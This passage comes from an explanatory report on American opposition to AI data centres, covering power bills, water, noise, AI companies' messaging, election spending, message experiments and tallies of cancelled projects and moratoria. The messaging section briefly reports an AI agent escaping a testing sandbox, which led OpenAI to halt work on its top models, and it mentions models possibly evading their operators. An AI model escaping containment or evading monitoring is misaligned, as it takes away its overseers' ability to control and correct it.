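Until recently, the first case was more common. Garimella cites two papers that found no good evidence that data centres had raised prices significantly through 2024. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group similarly found that average prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew more.

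Those findings stop just before the picture changed in PJM, the electricity market that covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres, including ones still to come, added $9.3 billion to the cost for the year beginning in June 2025. PJM serves about 67 million people:

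$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million = about $139 each

Businesses pay part of that cost, so the average household pays less than this figure implies. Still, residents of the PJM region are right to blame data centres for some of the increase in their bills.

Elsewhere, the link between data centres and higher bills is less clear. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by the Citizens Action Coalition, a consumer group, that Indiana households paid 17.5% more for utilities in 2025 than in 2024, but that figure includes every cause of higher bills, not just data centres. Regulators can also change who pays. After Oregon required large data centres to cover their share of grid costs, the state's biggest utility raised those centres' rates by 30% and cut residential rates by 1.3%, according to TechSpot.

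**Water.** Closed-loop cooling systems, which recirculate water, use far less of it than systems that evaporate it, but they often need more electricity. American data centres consumed an estimated 17 billion gallons in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 47 million gallons a day, while the country's public water systems supply roughly 39 billion:

47 million ÷ 39 billion = 0.12%

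Data centres can use a lot of one town's water, even though they are not draining the nation's. In 2021 Google's data centres consumed more than a quarter of the water used in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that most of the state's data centres used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. Residents need to know how much water the particular site uses, and they can't work that out from the national total or another town's experience.

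People who live closest to a data centre often have good reason to complain about noise, though it affects almost no one else. Cooling fans and generators can produce a constant low hum. Many noise limits use a decibel scale that gives little weight to low frequencies, so a site may comply and still keep people awake. Some sites don't comply. TechSpot describes a Michigan data centre whose neighbours compared the sound to a vacuum cleaner in the living room. The operator had to pay a fine for breaking the local noise ordinance and offered to buy nearby homes.

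**Jobs.** Supporters are more likely than opponents to be mistaken about jobs. In Gallup's survey, 55% of those in favour of a local data centre mentioned employment. Virginia's audit commission found that a typical data centre building employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors, although construction can employ around 1,500 at its peak. The case for tax revenue is stronger. In the five Virginia localities with the most established data centre industries, the commission found that the industry provided between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. When Pew asked about local jobs and tax revenue in August, between 21% and 24% of respondents called data centres mostly good for each, and similar shares called them mostly bad.

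Residents have good grounds to complain about **secrecy**. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or planned data centres had signed non-disclosure agreements. The city of The Dalles went to court to stop a newspaper from learning how much water Google used, and released the figures only after a legal fight of more than a year. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details from competitors, such as the price of land they have not yet bought. But people who cannot find out how much water a site will use are left to guess. Secrecy helps explain both the exaggerated claims about water and the refusal to believe corrections.

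### Why AI users oppose data centres

More than a billion people worldwide use AI, while the majorities against data centres come from American polls, so to some extent these are different people. Within the United States, however, they overlap a great deal. In the Annenberg survey, 79% of adults had used AI in the past month, and about 60% of those users opposed a local data centre:

0.79 × 0.60 = 47% of adults

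Since 61% of all adults were opposed, more than three in four opponents were AI users themselves.

People who use AI heavily seem to have a better opinion of it. Among heavy users, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of non-users, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for party, age, education and other differences. But the two groups differed little on data centres, with 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users opposing one in their area.

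A nurse who relies on a chatbot can oppose the data centre behind her house without being inconsistent. Imagine a data centre that serves ten million people and stands beside a town of 20,000. Even if everyone in the town used it, they would make up only 0.2% of its users, but they would live with nearly all of its noise. If every town refuses to host a data centre, AI may become slower or more expensive, but no single town can prevent that by accepting one.

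People may also use AI without being glad it exists. The share of adults who use it daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC, and some of these users may have had little choice. A clerk whose employer expects her to use a chatbot counts as a heavy user in a survey, even if she fears that it will replace her.

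## What have AI companies told the public, and does the message matter?

AI companies have described their technology to the public as a threat to human survival, a destroyer of jobs, a race against China, a source of abundance and an everyday tool. In experiments, changing the message usually shifts opinion only slightly, and researchers have rarely checked whether the change lasts. People seem to respond more to what a project would do to them and who would run it.

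### Five messages about AI

Some workers who fear that AI will replace them may have got the idea from an AI company. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. He said the companies building the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming.

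Amodei had signed a darker warning on 30 May 2023, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and many leading AI scientists. They said that governments and societies should take the risk of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Earlier industries had not warned that their own products might do this. Promoters of nuclear power promised cheap electricity, and Monsanto promised to feed the hungry.

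Companies have talked about China mainly when addressing the government. In March 2025, responding to a White House request for comments on its AI plans, OpenAI said that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that the major AI companies' responses to that request thoroughly adopted the language of national security. The paper argues that such language makes regulation very hard to defend, because it makes a choice with several reasonable answers look like a question of national survival.

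The two hopeful messages often appear together. On 8 June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), compared AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America. It promised faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The paper also gave modest examples, such as help with a medical bill, a small business or an ageing parent. These come closest to what Satya Nadella asked for at Davos, because readers can check them against their own lives.

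### How OpenAI combines them

In the same essay, Altman and Pachocki warned that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous, and wrote that the world needed an international organisation able to slow the most advanced AI development. But OpenAI's first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, and they expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They said this was because people will need AI's help to work out how to keep AI under control. That may be right, but a worried reader could reasonably ask why OpenAI is trying to speed up AI development if it wants an international organisation to be able to slow it.

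Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, mixed warning and optimism in a single paragraph, writing that jobs people had assumed were stable "may not hold", then that there was "something very freeing about this moment", according to The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output*.

OpenAI has also changed its message. In 2019 it held back the full version of a language model called GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Altman called holding back models in this way a "misplaced worry", according to Newswav's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI*. Yet that September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software.

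On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up humanity's control over its future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

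Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model assigns three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is the inverse, 4. That is the same average uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower score. Engineers can use perplexity to compare models, but a voter cannot tell from it whether a model could take her job or evade its operators.

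Altman and Brockman suggested that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also credited AI with scientific discoveries, new businesses, medical treatments and stronger national security, within a few sentences of mentioning danger and national rivalry.

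Mixed messages can be honest, since a technology can cure diseases and also be dangerous. They also don't necessarily confuse people. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, finds that many people hold both hopeful and fearful views of AI.

### Advertising in 2026

In July 2026, Miller asked why AI companies were doing nothing to explain themselves (*AI Companies Must Defend Themselves Against Backlash*, 2026). A month later, Farrell reported that Republicans were urging the leading companies to repair the image of data centres (*GOP urges top AI firms to do something about the toxic image*, 2026).

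The industry was already spending more on persuasion. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had increased its advertising and commissioned reports on the economic benefits of data centres, according to *Data center industry PR efforts are intensifying even as public opposition surges* (MATR, 2026). *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how technology executives also changed what they said about data centres in response to public pressure. In September, *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on a wave of advertising paid for by wealthy executives.

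SEJ's *The Data Center Industry’s PR Blitz Is Backfiring* (2026) describes a front group that praised data centres without disclosing who was backing it. This tactic is risky in towns where residents already complain about secrecy, because if they discover the backer, they have further evidence that the industry hides things.

AI companies have also used advertising to set themselves apart. After OpenAI decided to put ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran commercials during the February 2026 Super Bowl promising to keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude. Customers could check for themselves whether it kept that promise.

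### Election spending in 2026

Much of the industry's political money went through super PACs, American committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI companies and their leading executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of those groups, including Build American AI, do not have to disclose their donors. Build American AI presents its campaign against stricter rules as a grassroots movement, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political spending.

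Most of the election spending came from two rival networks, which Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, compares:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
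| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a co-author of New York State's AI safety law, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. He lost in June, and Leading the Future may have contributed to his defeat, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) adds that industry spending had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which was little help to an industry that most of them distrusted.

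An article reproduced in *What AI companies want*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, with two yet to face voters. But a group can build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races.

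Of those races, Leading the Future spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans backed by either network lost in the closest races, Stan reports. Some of the donors had lost enthusiasm by then. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give Leading the Future a second $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

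The election results show that AI money could not guarantee a win and could give an opponent a nickname. They are not enough to measure how well the advertisements persuaded people, because voters choose candidates for many reasons and no comparable group of voters went without the advertisements.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Experiments can isolate a message's effect by randomly assigning people to different messages. The largest such experiments on AI tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the results of these three online studies, which included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

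Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

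The table shows how much the headlines about human survival changed the average rating compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
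| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

The "uncertain" results did not pass a statistical test that allowed for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 in advance. With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce several apparent effects even if none of the hypotheses were true:

69 × 0.05 = about 3

The only sign of distraction was the 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which did not recur in the third study. Participants in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Existential concern did rise, but only by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range.

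People can therefore worry about both kinds of harm, at least straight after reading a few headlines. But regulators and funders have limited time and money, so one problem can crowd out another for them even if it doesn't for readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point. It accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple form of the distraction argument, but leaves the effect on institutions as an open question.

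### Which messages move people?

Warnings about extinction also seem poor at getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. It measured responses to messages, and agreeing with a message takes much less effort than going to a council meeting. Still, the result suggests Amodei's forecast about office jobs was more politically potent than the statement on extinction he had signed two years earlier.

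The race with China has been a more useful message for the industry, though its effect may be fading. The Rainey Center found voters sceptical when it presented data centres as a local nuisance, but support was firmer, especially among Republicans and independents, when it presented them as vital infrastructure for competing with China. Even so, only 32% said the country should make data centres easier to build if that increased local electricity demand. A later Rainey Center poll found that the argument about China still mattered but local concerns were becoming more important.

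Support for building data centres fell sharply while companies and the government were arguing that America was in a race with China. In March 2025, 65% of American voters supported building them across the country, compared with about 36% in April 2026, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. The argument did not prevent this decline, though support might have fallen further without it.

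A German study tested a general argument for data centres separately from the details of individual projects. *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* first reminded some people of the case for digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over its own computing, which raised support for building more data centres only marginally. The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people judge imaginary projects whose features vary at random, so that each feature's effect can be estimated separately. Respondents strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with the effect of a substantial rise in electricity prices.

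The German result gives some support to the idea, untested in American polls, that people object to who controls a data centre. But it concerns the operator's nationality and does not show whether Americans would prefer a publicly owned data centre to a private one. The result is discouraging for American companies trying to win support in Germany, because a new slogan would not change their nationality.

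One message is also unlikely to decide what people think of a local data centre, because they weigh many factors. In the National Security Institute's survey, a large majority of both supporters and opponents considered five or more. The institute also reports that people judge the whole AI industry when asked about a data centre. If so, frightening statements about AI could make data centres harder to build. But such statements cannot easily explain the jump in opposition during 2026, because the Annenberg Public Policy Center found no change in opinions of AI.

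Most of these results come from a single sitting. Hoes and Gilardi excluded people who had taken part in one study from the later ones and reported no follow-up, so their experiments cannot show whether the headlines had any effect a week later. Research on political advertising suggests that such effects may fade quickly. During the 2006 campaign for governor of Texas, Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and where television advertisements for the incumbent appeared. The advertisements strongly affected voters' preferences at first, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. An AI company that repeats its message for years might have a more lasting effect, though by then its audience will also have seen how the company behaves.

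### Does opposition come from ignorance?

Many campaigns to explain a technology to the public rest on what researchers call the deficit model, the belief that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge and will accept it once experts explain it. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* takes this view, attributing most of the hostility to data centres to "misinformation and social panic". As evidence, it points to Loudoun County in Virginia, one of the wealthiest counties in America, which had the largest concentration of data centres before the AI boom. Loudoun shows that a county can prosper with data centres, but its wealth does not prove that complaints about noise are mistaken, because a county can prosper from data centre taxes while the nearest households lose sleep.

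The deficit model predicts that people who know more about science will view it more favourably. Nick Allum and colleagues tested this in 2008 by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Knowing more scientific facts was weakly linked to a better opinion of science in general, and the link varied with the kind of science people were asked about.

Knowing more about AI seems to make people want more regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared people within each of seven countries. Those who knew more about AI were more likely to agree that it needed regulation, and so were those who thought it very risky. Trust in technology companies made no significant difference. If AI companies hope that educating the public will reduce demand for rules, they may be disappointed. However, *Understanding support for AI regulation* found that people who looked for information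 were more aware of European rules on AI, but this did not translate directly into support for new ones.

Similarly, Americans who have heard a lot about data centres are more critical of them than those who have heard a little. None of this proves that knowledge causes opposition, because people who are already worried may read more, and what they have heard may be wrong.

Ignorance does matter in some cases. In 2019 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that the most extreme opponents of GM food knew the least about science and genetics but thought they understood GM food best. Facts can also change minds, as a graph about reliability did in Bisconti's research on nuclear power. But the deficit model is wrong to treat every objection as a factual mistake. A resident may know how much water a data centre will use and still think it unfair that her town should supply it. People in the focus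 groups on GM crops asked who had decided and who would pay, and teaching them genetics would not have answered those questions.

The consultancy Escalent found that only 15% of people considered data centre companies a credible source on data centres. Federal agencies also scored 15%, while local electric utilities scored 24%. An independent inspector's figure for a data centre's water use could therefore persuade more people than the same figure in a company's advertisement.

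### The case for candour

A company that warns people about its product may frighten them. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated the public's dislike of systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all". Fear may also lead to attacks. Brockman published his thoughts on jobs less than two days after Altman was attacked twice. The Decoder presumed the attacks were linked to fears that AI threatens humanity. Altman called for people to de-escalate.

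Reassuring the public can backfire, as it did for British ministers who said beef was safe during the BSE epidemic, when people who had eaten it began to die. In 1993 Paul Slovic asked students how different news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. They said bad news would lower their trust more than good news would raise it. If the same holds for AI, a company that calls its systems safe could lose more trust from one visible failure than it gained from years of reassurance.

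A simple calculation shows why candour can also make reassurance more believable. Suppose that residents think there is a 50% chance that a new system is harmless. If the company would call it harmless whatever the truth, its statement tells them nothing and they should stay at 50%. Now suppose they know that the company admits to a danger half the time when there is one. When it says the system is harmless, the chance that it is right becomes:

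0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 67%

A company that calls every new model frightening doesn't help people recognise the one that should frighten them. OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 probably made its later warnings a little easier to ignore.

None of the AI experiments above compared a frank company with a reassuring one. The closest test is a set of vaccine experiments that Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues published in 2021. More than 13,000 Americans and Danes read different descriptions of a Covid-19 vaccine. Openly describing its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced that trust and did not make people more willing to take the vaccine.

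This suggests that a frank AI company should expect to lose some support at first, in return for being believed later. The comparison is imperfect because health authorities do not profit from vaccines as OpenAI profits from ChatGPT. People told about vaccines may also have been able to weigh a drawback against a benefit, such as side effects against protection from a disease. They cannot use a warning that AI might end humanity in a comparable way. Amodei's warning about jobs was easier to act on, since a student could consider it when choosing a career and a government could plan for unemployment.

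### Is alarm a form of marketing?

Critics suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. A company that says its product could overpower humanity is also telling investors and customers that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Talk of distant catastrophe may draw attention away from present harms that people could sue the company over. It may also lead to safety rules that are too expensive for small competitors. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on the dispute, describes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called such talk "fearmongering" and asked for a discussion of actual risks instead.

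*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) criticizes this reasoning step by step. The argument depends on extinction warnings causing hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the warnings. Even if the warnings did bring in money, it would not follow that they drew attention away from present harms. The paper also notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these threaten their brands. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi further weaken the claim about distraction, at least for ordinary readers.

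Those replies mostly do not address the possible effect on investors. A warning can be both sincere and profitable, so evidence that it helped a company raise money would not prove that its chief executive was lying. Amodei may believe his forecast about jobs, and an employer who hears it may conclude that he should buy Claude and hire fewer people.

A company's spending is better evidence of what it wants than its warnings. Anthropic has given at least $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That fits its warnings, although a sceptic could say that strict rules might also hurt its competitors. OpenAI's position has been less clear. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the policy ideas it published in April 2026 a real improvement and praised the suggestions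 for audits and incident reports. But he also pointed out in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) that OpenAI executives were behind Leading the Future, which wanted light regulation.

A company's warning is most convincing when the company gives something up by acting on it. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote that stopping work on OpenAI's best models in September had come "at a real competitive cost". If so, the decision is hard to dismiss as marketing. But outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what it had stopped and what it had lost as a result.

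## How much has local opposition slowed data centres?

Local opposition has stopped or delayed American data centre projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but construction still reached a record in the first half of 2026. Opponents blocked or delayed roughly 4% of the country's planned projects in those six months, and cancellations had removed roughly 9% of planned investment by October. The actual loss could be smaller, because developers would never have built some of those projects and may build others elsewhere. It could also be larger, because no count includes developers who stay away from hostile counties.

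### Three counts of stopped projects

Data Center Watch, run by the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Fortune (2026) gives its total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) give its later totals.

Heatmap Pro, the research service of the energy news company Heatmap, counts only cancelled projects. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports its yearly counts, and Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the value of the cancelled projects.

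Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*), counts projects stopped by community opposition. McLaren (2026) summarises its latest figures in *Data center cancellations double*.

| Tracker | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch (blocked or delayed) | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
| | January–March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion |
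| | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro (cancelled) | 2023 | 2 | – |
| | 2024 | 6 | – |
| | 2025 | 25 | – |
| | January–early October 2026 | – | at least $260 billion |
| Relae (stopped) | July–September 2025 | 7 | – |
| | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |

### Why the counts disagree

The estimates differ partly because the organisations count different things. Data Center Watch found $198 billion of projects blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. Heatmap Pro counted $260 billion of cancellations, but half of that dates from the third quarter, which leaves about $130 billion for the same months. Data Center Watch should have the higher total because it includes delays, though the two lists may not contain the same projects. Adding Data Center Watch's quarterly totals together could also count a project twice if it was delayed in February and blocked in May.

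In the third quarter, Heatmap Pro found about $130 billion of cancellations and Relae found $64 billion, a gap that definitions do not explain. A few very large projects could account for it. Relae's 16 projects averaged $4 billion each, so missing four or five of the biggest could halve a total. The values are also uncertain because planned spending is public for only about 60% of projects, which is why Heatmap considers its own figure an undercount.

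The trackers also have to decide whether opposition was the reason a project stopped. Local governments formally refused seven of Relae's 16 projects and ruled out four more with zoning bans. The reason is less clear for the other five, which the developers withdrew, because a developer may withdraw after losing a customer or failing to get enough electricity. In North Carolina, a developer that dropped a 250-megawatt project blamed changes to the zoning ordinance, according to Fortune (2026). Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings, and they may well have influenced the ordinance.

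Stricter counts are much smaller. By February 2026, the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, had identified only four cancellations that year in which public opposition played a key role, plus four projects unlikely to go ahead (*Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*, 2026). Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro sell research on these risks, so they have some interest in the risks looking large. But all the trackers show a steep rise since 2024.

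### What share of the build-out?

Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* puts the number of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030 at 3,146, worth about $3 trillion. Data Center Watch's figures for the first half of 2026 and Heatmap Pro's for the year to October then give:

(75 + 45) ÷ 3,146 = 3.8% of projects blocked or delayed

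$260 billion ÷ $3,000 billion = 8.7% of investment cancelled

Heatmap Pro's earlier figures point to a similar share. At the start of 2026 it knew of 770 planned data centres, of which at least 99 faced a local fight, and about 40% of projects with sustained opposition were eventually cancelled:

(99 ÷ 770) × 0.40 = 5%

These percentages compare less than a year of losses with five years of plans. If cancellations continued at the third quarter's pace, they would reach $520 billion a year, or 17% of the five-year total, though developers would keep proposing new projects. By October, roughly $1 trillion of investment faced meaningful local opposition, and opponents had defeated about half of the projects they fought that year.

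However, some of the cancelled data centres might never have been built anyway. According to Gizmodo, Peter Freed, Meta's former director of energy strategy, expected only about 10% of the projects then under way to be completed. Most of the others would presumably fail for lack of power, money or customers. But projects that get far enough to provoke a public fight may be more serious than average, so more than 10% of the cancelled ones might otherwise have opened.

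It is also misleading to compare the $260 billion with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. A developer spends the money for a large site over several years, and much of this year's spending goes to sites that already have approval, so the two figures do not show that opponents have stopped a third of the boom.

Construction figures show little sign of a general slowdown. The property company CBRE found record construction in the main North American markets in the first half of 2026, when they had 10.9 gigawatts of capacity and only 1.4% of it was vacant (Vincent, 2026, in *CBRE*). The amount under construction in those markets had fallen 6% during 2025, from 6,350 to 5,994 megawatts, the first fall since 2020 (Briefly, 2026). That could mean that developers had trouble starting projects, or that they finished more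 than they started.

Low vacancy shows that customers want more data centres than developers can supply. Local opposition could be one cause of that shortage, so low vacancy isn't evidence that opposition is harmless. CBRE now lists local approvals, along with power and fibre-optic connections, among the limits on developers.

Other causes of delay make it hard to isolate the effect of opposition. The data firm Sightline Climate expected that up to half of the world's data centres due in 2026 could be late, and blamed power constraints and equipment shortages as well as community opposition (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026). Builders had not visibly started on as much as 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 by February, and a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes claims that half of American data centres are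 delayed or cancelled. It agrees that some are late, but it found enough sites on schedule for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, to meet its target of 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

### Pauses by state governments

New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on data centres on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for those able to use 50 megawatts or more. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) says the pause will last up to one year, but the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date and lasts until the state completes a study of the industry's effects on electricity, water, air and host communities. The order doesn't apply to data centres mainly used for medical care, education, manufacturing or certain research, or to applications the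 state had already accepted as complete.

Maine nearly acted first. In April its legislature passed a bill, LD 307, to freeze approvals for data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, according to LexisNexis. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, although she supported a moratorium. Office of Governor Janet Mills' *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* explains that she wanted an exemption for a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22% of the town's tax base, and the town had worked on the project for two years. Supporters of the bill then won a majority to override her, 72 to 65, but needed two-thirds, The Maine Monitor reports:

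137 × 2/3 = 91.3, so 92 votes

They were 20 short. A statewide ban would have overruled a town that wanted a data centre, much as Congress overruled Nevada's refusal to host a nuclear waste store.

Texas paused projects without calling it a moratorium. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's power grid, and halted approvals until the audits were done (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The grid operator had already planned some audits, so the order did not cause all of the delay (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). By 18 November, state environmental regulators were reviewing permits again (FOX 4, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). Heatmap's $260 billion does not include every project the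 order held up.

LexisNexis found data centre bills in at least 39 states by mid-May. Ten of those states had enacted some, but the bills covered many subjects besides pauses. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 15 states had considered a pause by late July. It argues that pauses won't slow projects already under construction, and reports that a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has made little progress.

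The November elections may matter more than New York's order. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine both want data centre pauses, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Atlanta had just overtaken Northern Virginia in data centre construction, so a pause in Georgia would affect one of the industry's busiest markets.

### Local moratoria and ballot measures

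Most of the pauses have come from towns and counties. Local governments have adopted more than 300 bans or moratoria since 2023, the vast majority in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By 7 October, nearly 500 communities had one (ABC 10 News, 2026, *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*). Brookings counted only "at least 100" in late July, so these totals depend heavily on who counts and how. In California, local governments have passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans since June (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

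The United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, so about 1.3% of them have acted. But many of the rest have no suitable land or power lines, and a moratorium may cover the best site in a region. Aton (2026) notes in *Coming to a county near you* that most local measures give officials time to write standards rather than permanently ban data centres. Even so, developers have to follow hundreds of different sets of rules, which takes time and money.

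Some communities act before anyone proposes a data centre there. Data Center Watch (2026) reports in *Briefing 09/24/2026* that Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Independence County, Arkansas, had no proposal either but imposed a moratorium through 2031 because its water supply is limited. Developers who are refused in one town may find that the next already has a moratorium.

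On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock counts 13 states. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ten Ohio cities and villages voted to change their charters to restrict very large data centres, several by more than 70%.

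Citizens started more than half of the measures, so places with organised opposition were more likely to hold a vote. Yet the overall result, 77% against data centres, is close to the level of opposition in national polls. In Annenberg's summer survey, 81% of people who took a side opposed a local data centre. This suggests that opponents were willing to vote the way they answered polls.

### Ireland and the Netherlands

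Ireland restricted data centres mainly because it was short of grid capacity. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, compared with about 4% in the United States in 2023. From around 2022, EirGrid, the grid operator, in effect stopped offering them new connections near Dublin. South Dublin's councillors also voted in 2022 to bar new data centres, but the national government made them drop the ban. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, on condition that data centres supply their own generation or storage and match most of their annual demand with new Irish renewable power.

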